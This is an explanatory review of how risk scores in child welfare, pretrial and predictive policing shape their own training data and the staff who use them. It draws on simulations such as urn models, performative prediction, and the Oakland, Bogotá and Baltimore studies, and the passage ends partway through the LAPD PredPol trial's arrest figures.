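# Feedback loops in risk scores used by public agencies: effects on data and staff

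## How a risk score can change its own data and its users

A risk score is a number that a statistical model computes from past records to estimate how likely a person, family or place is to have a given outcome. Public agencies use these scores to help decide which families to investigate for child abuse, where to send police and which defendants to hold in jail before trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60 percent of the US population lives where judges use such tools in pretrial decisions. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey that found 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare and 11 were using it.

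In a feedback loop, a risk score influences an agency's decisions, the decisions produce new records, and analysts use those records to compute later scores. The score also affects its users. Call screeners, judges and caseworkers may defer to it, resist it, or lose practice in judging without it.

### One referral, from the call to the next model

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores reports made to its child welfare hotline. In a hypothetical case, a teacher calls because a nine-year-old keeps coming to school hungry. Her report is called a referral. County staff can screen it in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out, which closes it. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a call screener checks the details with the caller and against official records, adds the rest of the household, matches the names against the county's data warehouse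 and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool returns a score from 1 to 20. An early version weighted more than 100 factors for each child, according to the department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018).

Suppose the score is 19. For scores of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects screening in. Supervisors can override that default and regularly do, but this one does not. An investigator, who never sees the score, visits the family. The agency opens a case, and fourteen months later a judge orders the child's removal from the home. The county now has a new row of data that combines what it had on file about the family on the day of the call with the outcome, a removal within two years. If analysts fit a new version of the model on records that include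 this row, the feedback loop closes. Such updates do happen. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) dates Version 1 of the tool to August 2016 and Version 2 to December 2018, though whether an update closes a loop depends on which years of records the analysts used.

If the same family scored 10 and had no child under seven, the software would preselect screening out the call, as it does for all such families scoring 12 or below. Unless someone overrode that choice, no investigator would visit, and the county might learn nothing more unless someone called again. The same household would therefore have quite different files depending on its score.

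### Labels, and what they leave out

In this example, the removal order is the label, the recorded outcome that analysts train a model to predict. Choosing a label is partly a policy decision. Allegheny's first model predicted new referrals as well as removals. Later versions dropped new referrals because high scores could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

Most labels in this field are proxy outcomes, meaning recorded outcomes that stand in for the outcome of interest. In its public description, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score as estimating the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". The label is a judge's order, but a child can suffer harm that never reaches a court. Criminal justice tools have the same problem with arrests, which depend on where police patrol and what people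 report as well as on who commits crimes. A proxy can also make its own failure hard to detect. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used health care algorithm that looked fair across racial groups when evaluators measured need by cost. Black patients typically had lower costs than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, and the disparity appeared only when researchers measured health directly.

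A proxy records the wrong thing, and sometimes there is no record at all, because an agency learns the outcome only for cases that received a certain decision. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. For example, a detained defendant cannot miss a court date, so nobody finds out what that person would have done on release. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child welfare, noting that agencies observe foster placement only among the referrals they screen in.

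The decision that produces the outcome data determines which scoring errors stay hidden. A child welfare hotline investigates reports with high scores, so it can discover that a score was too high, but when a score is too low it closes the file without detecting the error. In bail courts, judges release defendants with low scores, so the court learns that a score was too low when a defendant fails to appear. A defendant whose score was too high may be kept in jail, and the court then never learns whether they would have appeared.

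Retraining means fitting a model again on newer records, including those that staff made while the earlier model was in use. Retraining on selectively labelled records can go badly wrong even if nobody changes their behaviour. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example in which every person has the good outcome, such as repaying a loan, but only a tenth have a certain trait. The lender's model favours that trait, so the lender accepts only that tenth and sees only their repayments. Fitting the model to these accepted applicants gives the trait the largest weight the setup permits, although fitting it to everyone would give the trait no weight. The example is a worst case with a single adjustable weight, and it doesn't show how often real agencies come near it.

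Retraining a risk score does not always create a feedback loop. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points out that if new cases enter the training data regardless of what the agency decided about them, the data set grows, but selecting cases for the training data does not create a loop. A loop could still arise if the agency's decisions changed the outcomes themselves.

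### Four ways a decision reaches the data

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and sorted feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision affects. For public agencies, their scheme reduces to four effects, which often occur together.

The most familiar feedback loop concerns which cases people examine. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, describes a neighbourhood with average crime that police watch more closely than others. They register more crime there than elsewhere, and because the figures seem to justify the extra policing, they send more officers. People can also choose to stop doing the things that generate data about them. Pagan and colleagues give the example of speech recognition products that work poorly for non-native speakers, who stop using them and so stop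 supplying the recordings that might improve them.

Decisions also change what officials record about a person, even when the person's behavior stays the same. An investigator who visits a home can note an empty refrigerator that would otherwise go unrecorded. A parolee under a curfew can commit a violation by staying out late, which is not a violation for people without a curfew.

Decisions based on a risk score can also change the outcome the score predicts. Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, gives the example of a parole curfew, which limits the jobs a parolee can take and may make unlawful behaviour more likely. He also cites research from Philadelphia in which pretrial detention raised conviction rates and reduced later income. In cases like these, the prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts. Help that works has the opposite effect on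 the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a hospital readmission model whose high scores prompt successful treatment. The patients do well, and a model retrained on their records underestimates the risk for later patients who may not get the treatment. If the hospital then withdrew the help, readmissions could rise again and the next model could predict higher risk again.

Finally, decisions supply features, or input variables, for later scores. A repaid loan raises the credit score that the next lender sees. In child welfare, the main such feature is a family's history with the agency. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a screening tool similar to Allegheny's, reports that most of the algorithm's predictive power came from past involvement with child protective services. In the sample, 71 percent had such a family history. An investigation that finds nothing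 may therefore still affect the score at the next call, depending on how the model codes past contacts.

### When an error grows and when it shrinks

A loop may enlarge an error, preserve it or reduce it. The amplification factor, g, is the size of an error after one round of the loop divided by its size before. If a model puts the risk in one district 10 percentage points too high and g stays constant, the error after n rounds is 10 × gⁿ percentage points.

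| g | At the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The value of g depends on how closely staff follow the score, how much their decisions alter the records, and how much the new records count in the next model. If extra patrols in the district record offences that would have gone unrecorded elsewhere, and those records raise the district's predicted risk in the next model, g can exceed 1. If the agency investigates the high scores, finds less than the model predicted and feeds those findings back, g falls below 1. The value need not stay constant, because a department has a limited number of patrols and a probability cannot exceed 100 percent.

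Even when g is low, the error can persist because a biased source of records can add new error every round. Suppose each round halves the inherited error but skewed arrest data add 2 points. An error of 10 points then falls to 7, 5.5 and 4.75 over three rounds, and levels off at 4.

Pagan and colleagues obtained both results in simulations of one system, a recommender for an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In one run, users who received no recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from the group that was larger at the time. The group with less interest in the content shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed there. In another run, the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round brought in accurate new information about users, and the underestimate almost disappeared. These are toy models,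 but they show that a feedback loop is not necessarily harmful. The terms "positive" and "negative" feedback don't reliably indicate harm either, because engineers use them to mean amplifying and dampening, while other writers often mean good and bad.

A model can be stable without being accurate. Valdrighi and colleagues restate a theorem in which a factor much like g, if it is below 1, ensures that repeated retraining settles on one model. That model fits the data its own use generates, which may not represent everyone. The simulated platform on which one group shrank to 89 of the 1,000 users had also reached an equilibrium. Accuracy on the agency's own records can mislead in the same way. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), which studied image and language models, found that retraining a deployed model can make it more useful while amplifying its biases. One remedy in the literature is data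 from outside the loop, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites work in which fresh or accumulated real data stabilised such systems. To measure g, an evaluator similarly needs some evidence of the true risk that the score has not influenced.

### Tools with fixed weights

Many tools in criminal justice are static, meaning their designers set the weights once and nobody refits them on local records. These tools have no retraining loop, but their inputs can still change. The Public Safety Assessment, which judges consult before trial, adds points for prior misdemeanours, felonies and convictions. Laufer observes that a felony conviction will raise every later assessment for the rest of the person's life. If a high score contributed to the conviction, for instance through detention before trial, it has also raised the person's later scores without any change to the formula.

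Laufer used an urn model from probability theory to simulate how far this could go. Each of 30 identical defendants began with a 50 percent chance of a high-risk classification and went through 15 assessments. When each classification had little influence on the next, everyone stayed near 50 percent. When the influence was strong, chance differences in the early rounds pushed most people towards one extreme or the other. Laufer calls the results purely theoretical, and he assumed the strength of the influence. Design choices can weaken the effect. For example, the Public Safety Assessment uses missed court dates from the past two years, so some entries matter less over time.

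### How the score changes the people who use it

Staff decisions produce the records, so a change in how staff judge cases also changes the data. The effect critics raise most often is deference, including automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes officials who "rubber stamp" a recommendation because they lack the time, context or skills to assess the case, or because following the computer reduces their own responsibility. A single number appeals to a worker who faces the hundreds of data elements that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes in Allegheny's files. Liu and colleagues find mixed evidence on the effect of heavy workloads, with overstretched staff sometimes ceasing to respond to scores and sometimes relying on them too much.

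Staff can correct a score's errors by overriding it, but they can also introduce new errors if they override it unevenly. After a 2011 law pressed Kentucky judges to consider a pretrial score, white defendants gained more leniency than Black defendants at the same risk level.

Some workers change the data they enter into the tool. Liu and colleagues cite fieldwork in child welfare in which caseworkers manipulated the inputs to get the result they wanted, because this was the only way to recover some discretion. Allegheny's screeners reran the tool with slightly different data to find out how it calculated its scores. If an altered entry stays in the file, it can become a feature for a later score, and an analyst who retrains the model cannot easily tell it from an unaltered one.

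Deskilling is harder to establish. It means that workers lose the ability to judge unaided, or never acquire it, because a tool does part of the work. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) offers a way to measure it in a randomised trial. The paper's "skilling effect" compares how two groups perform without the tool, one that had used it on every case until then and one that never had it. Worse outcomes among the previous users would suggest deskilling. A "habituation effect" compares people who have had the tool all along with people who are seeing it for the first time. The algorithm stays fixed throughout, so changes in staff can be distinguished from changes in the model.

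Few trials could have detected either effect. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 51 dealt with behaviour that changes over repeated use, and more than half were in medicine. For public agencies, *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) lists caseworkers' loss of skill through lack of practice as a threat, but does not measure it. The closest testimony comes from recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), who knew they were depriving themselves of skills by handing research to generative AI. Some junior recruiters came to fear parts of the job. Recruiters do different work with a different technology, so their testimony suggests only that caseworkers may lose skills too, a possibility worth testing.

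An agency might also assign fewer or less experienced people to a task once a tool shortens it. Tools also create work. Saxena and Guha, who spent two years at a child welfare agency, saw caseworkers take on extra "repair work" to restore processes that algorithms had disrupted. Agencies adopt algorithms partly because of high turnover and heavy workloads, so turnover after adoption is weak evidence that the score caused it.

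### Questions to ask of each case

Agencies differ in all these respects, and five questions bring out the differences that matter most.

1. What is the label? An arrest, a removal order and a missed court date each leave out something different, and each takes its own time to arrive. A two-year label means that a referral scored today cannot supply a complete outcome until two years from now.
2. Who produces it? It may be a police officer, a judge, a caseworker or a member of the public who makes a report.
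3. Does the score affect that person? An officer on a patrol that a forecast requested is in a different position from an Allegheny investigator, who never sees the number. Even the investigator, though, visits only the families that somebody screened in.
4. Does anyone retrain the model, and on which records? If nobody does, the score can still change its own inputs, such as prior contacts.
5. Do staff learn how their cases turn out? Wang and Baiocchi cite research in which people adjusted their trust in an algorithm according to whether its advice led to a good result. A screener who closes a referral and never hears of the family again has no such result to go on.

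## Simulated predictive policing in Oakland and Baltimore

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen next, so that departments can send patrols there. Officers sent to a street may then record crimes on it, so a forecast can affect the crime records within a single shift. Much of the theory of feedback loops therefore uses patrols as its example. This work relies heavily on simulation because it lets researchers set the true crime rate, which nobody knows for a real neighbourhood.

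Police records include discovered incidents, which are crimes that officers find themselves, such as a drug sale they see on patrol, and reported incidents, which are crimes that the public brings to the police, such as a burglary. A patrol directly adds only discovered incidents, so how strong the feedback loop can be depends largely on their share of the records.

### Drug crime in Oakland

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac asked what would have happened if police in Oakland, California, had used PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, to look for drug crime. PredPol is based on the mathematics of earthquakes and aftershocks. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) gives the published formula, in which the forecast for a district is a constant background rate plus a contribution from every past incident there. An incident t days old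 contributes θωe^(−ωt), where θ is the average number of further incidents that one incident sets off and ω controls how fast the effect fades. For example, if θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, a newly recorded incident raises the forecast by 0.02 incidents a day, and about half of that increase remains after a week.

The formula uses the dates and places of incidents but no patrol data, so a drug arrest made only because an officer was standing on the corner raises the forecast as much as a burglary that a victim phoned in.

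Lum and Isaac fed the algorithm the drug crimes that Oakland's police had recorded. To estimate drug crime without relying on police records, they built a synthetic population of likely users by combining public health data on who uses drugs with census data on who lives where. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, reports that estimated drug use was spread widely across the city, while recorded drug crime clustered in a few neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods, where the police had already recorded most of their drug crimes.

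The simulation then let patrols find extra drug crimes and add them to the records. According to Ensign and colleagues, the forecasts moved substantially away from the estimated rate and kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods.

The finding about where the algorithm would have sent police is stronger than the finding about growth over time. It uses only real police records and a published formula, with no feedback, and shows the software reproducing an existing pattern. The growth over time depends on how many extra crimes the researchers assumed a patrol would find. Both findings also depend on the benchmark, which assumes that people commit drug offences where they live, an assumption that fits possession at home better than street dealing.

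### A patrol as a draw from an urn

Ensign and colleagues modelled the problem with one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds balls of two colours, one for each district, and each ball stands for a recorded crime. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district it represents. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour. The chance of finding a crime equals the district's true crime rate, λ_A or λ_B. This assumption favours the software, because it means that officers are equally good at finding crime in both districts.

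Write n_A and n_B for the numbers of balls. The officer goes to A with probability n_A/(n_A + n_B), so the chance of gaining an A ball that day is λ_A × n_A/(n_A + n_B). The chance for B has the same denominator. When one chance is divided by the other, the denominator cancels, and for every A ball the urn gains on average

(λ_B × n_B) / (λ_A × n_A)

B balls. In percentage terms, B's pile always grows λ_B/λ_A times as fast as A's. Whenever one quantity's percentage growth is a fixed multiple of another's, it is proportional to a power of the other, so on the average path

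n_B = c × n_A^(λ_B/λ_A)

where c depends on the starting numbers. If A has more crime, the exponent is below 1 and B's pile falls further and further behind.

Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10 percent of the time in district A and 8 percent of the time in district B, and each district starts with 100 balls. The exponent is then 0.8. District A has 56 percent of the crime, so a department that matched patrols to crime would send 56 percent of them there.

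| Balls for A | Balls for B | A's share of patrols | Patrols needed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 631 | 61% | about 15,600 |
| 10,000 | 3,981 | 72% | about 148,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 158,489 | 86% | about 12 million |

Ensign and colleagues prove that A's share of patrols eventually approaches 100 percent, however small the difference in crime rates. In their example, a district with a rate of 11 percent ends up with every patrol, and a district with a rate of 10 percent gets none. But at one patrol a day, A would need about 400 years to reach 72 percent. A department with 100 patrols a day would reach that level in four years but would still need more than three centuries to reach 86 percent.

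Over a realistic period, the starting records matter more than runaway feedback. If the two districts have identical crime rates but the urn starts with 80 balls for A and 20 for B, A keeps 80 percent of the patrols on average, indefinitely. If A has the higher crime rate, as in the table, but starts with 100 balls against 900 for B because police previously neglected A, it catches up only when each district has about 5.9 million balls.

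The slowness comes from the urn keeping balls from earlier rounds. If the department refitted its model only on the latest round of finds, A's odds of getting a patrol would grow by a quarter every round, and an even split would become 90 percent for A after ten rounds. Real software falls between these extremes. To imitate it, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day.

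"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" used Lum and Isaac's Oakland data to test a model in which a ball drawn from an urn decides which of two districts is patrolled, and incidents found there add balls for that district. The district with the most recorded incidents started with 609 balls, the runner-up with 379 and a randomly chosen district with 7. Estimated drug use differed far less, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. On those estimates, the top district should have received 56.7 percent of patrols when paired with the runner-up and 61.0 percent when paired with the random district. In both pairings, the top district was receiving all the patrols by the end of 1,000 simulated days.

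### Discounting what patrols find

The same paper proposes a correction. After a find, the department draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball is the other colour. A district that gets 90 percent of the patrols therefore has 90 percent of its finds left out of the data.

If 90 patrols go to district A and 10 to district B, and the crime rate is 10 percent in both, officers find nine crimes in A and one in B. This makes A look nine times as dangerous. The filter keeps a tenth of the crimes found in A and nine tenths of those found in B, so each district adds 0.9 records on average. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

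The filter works on the data that go into a program, so a department could apply it without access to the program's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol in a simulation of 300 years, retraining the program on the previous 180 days of records. Unfiltered forecasts varied widely from run to run, while filtered ones were noisy but centred on the correct ratio. However, the filter discards most of the evidence from heavily patrolled places and requires a department to know how likely it was to patrol each district. It also cannot help if officers find a larger fraction of the crime in one district than in another.

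Reported incidents also weaken the loop, because they come in whether or not an officer is present. The following long-run shares come from applying Ensign and colleagues' equation for mixed records to the example's crime rates. They assume, as Ensign and colleagues do, that reports follow true crime exactly.

| Weight on reported incidents | Weight on discovered incidents | A's long-run share of patrols |
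|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 58% |
| 100% | 0% | 56% |

Giving reports even a small weight prevents total runaway, but the result is exactly right only when the records contain no discovered incidents. The paper correctly concludes that reports cannot remove the problem without the filter, although the remaining error in this example is under three percentage points when reports and discovered incidents have equal weight.

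Police learn of most crimes through reports. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures in which victims or witnesses report around 80 percent of the crimes that reach the police, and officers at the scene report about 6 percent. If discovered incidents made up only 6 percent of the records in the example, A's share would settle within half a point of its share of crime. The urn model therefore gives much more reason for concern about drug offences, which police largely find themselves, than about burglary.

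### When victims do not report

The companies that sold these programs made a similar argument. PredPol said its forecasts used no data on arrests, drug offences or traffic citations, and the makers of HunchLab, a rival product, said their crime data came from victims' reports. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested whether using such data is enough to make the forecasts fair.

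Researchers used a survey that asked about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of a crime and whether they had told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who reported ranged from 13 percent in one district to 33 percent in others. The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey, deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported, and trained an earthquake-style model like PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked 50 hot spots, each one kilometre square, and the researchers compared them with the 50 squares that had the most crime when unreported crimes were included.

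Usaquén, where 13 percent of victims reported crimes, received on average only 20.4 percent of the hot spots it should have had, while Kennedy, where 28 percent reported, received 126.1 percent of its share. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with low reporting, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as a square in Kennedy to qualify as a hot spot. A simple moving average produced similar distortions, so the earthquake formula was not the cause.

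Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for underreporting by dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate. This produced roughly the right number of hot spots in many districts, but often in the wrong squares, because the adjustment raises the forecast for every square in a district by the same factor. A better correction would need a reporting rate for each square kilometre, which no survey provides. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) suggests a more modest check, which compares an area's reporting profile with those of similar areas to flag unusual records but does not estimate how much crime is missing from them.

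The Bogotá errors did not follow wealth in any simple way. Usaquén is one of the city's richest districts, and the districts that received too many hot spots were mostly middle or working class. Patrols never change the records in the simulation, so there is no feedback, and the error persists but does not grow. A loop could still form if policing changed how willing people are to call the police. Akpinar and colleagues cite research from Milwaukee in which residents, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, reported far fewer crimes after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man.

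### When retraining settles, and on what

The urn describes one particular system. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, looked for a general condition under which repeated retraining settles down. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data that the model is supposed to predict. Their theorem, the one that Valdrighi and colleagues restate, uses these quantities:

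- θ is the set of weights in the model (a different θ from PredPol's).
- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can shift when the weights change by one unit. The paper measures the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least work it would take to reshape one distribution into the other, as if both were piles of soil.
- β, the smoothness, concerns the loss, which is the penalty for wrong predictions. It caps how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the weights change by one unit.
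- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature the loss has as the weights vary. A high γ means a steep-sided bowl, in which shifting the data barely moves the lowest point.

If an agency refits its model each round to the data that the previous model produced, models from any two starting points end each round at most εβ/γ times as far apart as they began it. When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining therefore converges on a single stable model from any starting point. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the bound for t rounds as (εβ/γ)^t. If "error" means distance from the stable model, εβ/γ is thus an upper limit on the amplification factor.

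Above the threshold, retraining can fail to settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome happens only when the model predicts that it won't, so the model alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0. A district where patrols prevented all crime would behave the same way. An officer would patrol one month and there would be no crime on record, so no officer would be sent the next month and crime would return.

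Even when retraining settles on a stable model, that model need not be accurate. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance would be 70 percent if the forecast had no influence, and each point of the forecast above 50 percent adds a quarter of a point. A forecast of 70 percent then produces heads 75 percent of the time. Retraining raises the forecast to 75 percent, which raises the chance of heads to 76.25 percent, and further retraining settles at about 76.7 percent. The forecast then matches the results, but 6.7 points of the chance of heads are due to the forecast itself.

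If the forecast affects only what police record and not the crime itself, the stable forecast overstates crime by 6.7 points, and the error does not appear in the department's own data. Minimizing loss would not help. In this example, the forecast with the lowest loss is 90, which raises the true chance to 80. That forecast is a worse estimate, but it makes the outcomes easier to predict.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that the gap can be much larger. In one example, with β and γ both equal to 1 and ε at 0.75, each round of retraining shrinks the model's weight by a quarter, so it converges to zero, the weight with the highest loss. The paper compares a stable model to a person in an online echo chamber, who hears only agreement. Patrols can become stable in the same way. If a department sends every officer to district A and uses only discovered incidents,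 every recorded crime comes from A, and retraining gives the department no reason to send officers elsewhere.

A department cannot use the theorem to tell whether its own loop is safe. The theorem assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution of data, and applying it requires measuring ε. No police department is known to have published such a measurement, and the commercial programs may not have a loss function that meets the theorem's conditions.

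### The same loop with different models

*Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), shows how much the choice of model matters. The agency's researchers assumed that only a third of crimes are recorded and that a police visit makes detection five times as likely. In their first simulation, two neighbourhoods had the same crime rate, but one began with 20 percent of the patrols and the other with 80 percent.

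When the simulated department divided its patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the 20–80 split did not change, as in the urn with equal crime rates. The researchers then replaced the proportional rule with naive Bayes, a simple machine learning classifier, and after about 40 weeks the second neighbourhood had every patrol. In ten runs from an equal start, the classifier amplified random differences until one neighbourhood had every patrol. This happened to each neighbourhood in five of the runs, and took anywhere from 75 weeks to more than 400.

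With no reports from the public, simulated patrols could end up in the neighbourhood with less crime if the crime there was easier to see. Most patrols could also go to the neighbourhood with less crime if true crime rates were nearly equal and residents of one neighbourhood were more than twice as likely to report crime. Equal reporting rates reduced the runaway feedback.

A second simulation used an earthquake-style model and 25 neighbourhoods with identical crime, though the historical records showed higher figures for five of them. After a year, the model's estimates had risen for those five and fallen for the others, and the pattern held through the second year. The rule for placing patrols may explain part of this. A department that always sends most of its officers to a fixed number of top-ranked areas has to choose some, even when all have equal crime. A 2022 simulation by Chapman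 and colleagues sent police only to the ten top-ranked areas. It produced hot spots from random crime within 48 days, but none when the researchers removed the feedback.

The most detailed comparison uses data from Baltimore, where police began using predictive tools around 2018. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) replayed the city's real crime records for 300 days starting in January 2019. They compared PredPol with two versions of ordinary hot-spot mapping, which smooths past crimes into a density map without giving recent ones extra weight. One version used records from the past month, and the other used records from at least the past year.

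The researchers ran each model 20 times in each of eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults) and the data given to the model (discovered incidents alone or discovered incidents plus reports of 40 percent of crimes). One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime there, two officers together had a 75 percent chance, and so on.

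PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. In six of them it also had the smallest racial gap in patrols relative to crime. But its advantage tended to erode, and on the last day the long-memory hot-spot map detected the most crimes in six settings. The table shows the number of settings in which each kind of inequality grew during the simulation.

| Model | Inequality among neighbourhoods (two measures) | Racial gap in share of patrols | Racial gap in patrols relative to crime |
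|---|---|---|---|
| PredPol | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Hot-spot map, past month | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Hot-spot map, a year or more | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

When PredPol used only data on aggravated assaults, patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods, as the Oakland study would suggest. When it used data on all crimes, they drifted towards White neighbourhoods, including Canton and Mount Vernon, in most settings.

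Amplification also fluctuated. Semsar and colleagues replayed actual crimes, whose locations changed with the seasons and other events, so a new cluster of reports could pull patrols away from the areas where they had concentrated. The racial gap then narrowed for a time. In every such case, patrols had initially favoured one group's neighbourhoods and were shifting towards the other's, so the gap might have closed and reopened in the opposite direction if the simulation had continued. The drift in the urn model never reverses because its crime rates are constant.

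These results are weak evidence that replacing PredPol with an ordinary crime map would be fairer, since both kinds of model developed feedback loops. They also don't establish which is better over several years. The models already ranked differently on the last day than they did on average, and eight settings from one city are a small sample.

### Simulated patrols and real ones

All the simulations with feedback assume that patrols go where the model predicts crime and that the crimes they find are used in the next forecast. In practice, a sergeant may ignore the map, or a department may leave arrests out of the data, as PredPol said it did. Each of these weakens or breaks the feedback loop.

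The number of crimes a patrol discovers in these simulations is mostly a guess. The agency's researchers chose their fivefold increase for convenience, and Baltimore's 50 percent chance of discovery per officer looks high, since officers at the scene report only 6 percent of crimes. Akpinar and colleagues cite a field experiment in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 hot-spot patrols produced four arrests. If that is typical, patrols aimed at violent and property crime add almost nothing to the arrest data, and a feedback loop would have to arise in some other way, such as through minor offences or a change in residents' reporting. But officers may be more suspicious in a place that software has marked as dangerous, and so record more crime there than the number of officers alone would explain. Semsar and colleagues list this among the effects they left out.

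The urn model also leaves out deterrence, because it adds a record whenever a patrol finds a crime but doesn't account for crimes that patrols prevent. If patrols do prevent crime, recorded crime declines where officers have been, and the next forecast sends them elsewhere. That would counteract the runaway feedback, but Akpinar and colleagues point out that it could also take patrols away from places where they were preventing crime.

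Even replaying real records does not solve the problem of unrecorded crime. The Baltimore researchers had to treat the police database as a complete list of crimes, so their measure of true crime included any bias already in the database. They also applied one reporting rate to the whole city, so their simulation could not reproduce the kind of error found in Bogotá.

To measure the feedback loop in a real department, an evaluator would need a log of where patrols actually went, records that show whether each report came from an officer or a member of the public, and an estimate of crime that does not come from the police. Victim surveys are the best candidate for that estimate, but they generally record where victims live, not where the crimes took place.

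## Police maps and lists in Los Angeles and Chicago

Police have used forecasts in the form of maps of risky places and lists of risky people. Researchers and inspectors have studied both closely enough to test parts of the simulated loop, but nobody has measured the whole loop in a working department. The evidence suggests that the loop was weak, and perhaps reversed, for maps built on burglary and car theft data. The lists were more exposed to it because a stop or an arrest could directly raise a person's score.

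### The PredPol trial

The main field test of PredPol ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day a crime analyst and the algorithm separately marked 20 boxes per shift, each 150 metres square, as likely places for burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles. Officers received one of the two maps, chosen at random. The maps looked the same, and neither patrol officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers were to use their free time to "get in the box" and choose their own tactics there (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015, *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*).

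The algorithm predicted crime more accurately than the analysts did. On days when officers used its map, 4.2 percent of the targeted crimes fell inside its boxes, compared with 2.2 percent on days when they used the analysts' maps. But the analysts were a modest benchmark. In the one Los Angeles division where the researchers made the comparison, the analyst did no better than a map based only on counts of the past week's crimes.

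The evidence that the patrols reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues estimated that every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the algorithm's boxes prevented about one crime, which came to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4 percent. Patrols in the analysts' boxes had no statistically significant effect. But the experiment randomized only which map officers got, not how long they spent in the boxes, and the 7.4 percent comes from comparing days with more and less patrol time. Officers have more free time on quiet days, so crime could be lower on heavily patrolled days even if the patrols prevented none.

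Comparing the two maps would help with that problem, since quiet days affect both. But the difference between their estimated effects is smaller than its standard error, so the trial cannot show that the algorithm's map prevented more crime than the analysts' map. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) concede this in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, a later analysis of the same trial.

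People with a stake in PredPol wrote both papers. Five of the 2015 paper's seven authors held stock in the company, and the other two worked for police forces that took part in the research. Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of the arrests paper's three authors were co-founders and directors of the company. Both papers include enough detail for others to check the numbers, including results unfavorable to the software.

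### Who was arrested

Brantingham and colleagues examined whether the algorithm's map changed the racial make-up of arrests. The table shows the sum of their counts for the three divisions. They adjusted the counts because one division had fewer days with the algorithm's map.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests across the three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black share | 41.0% | 40.6% |
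| Latino share | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black share inside the boxes | 48.5% | 55.8% |

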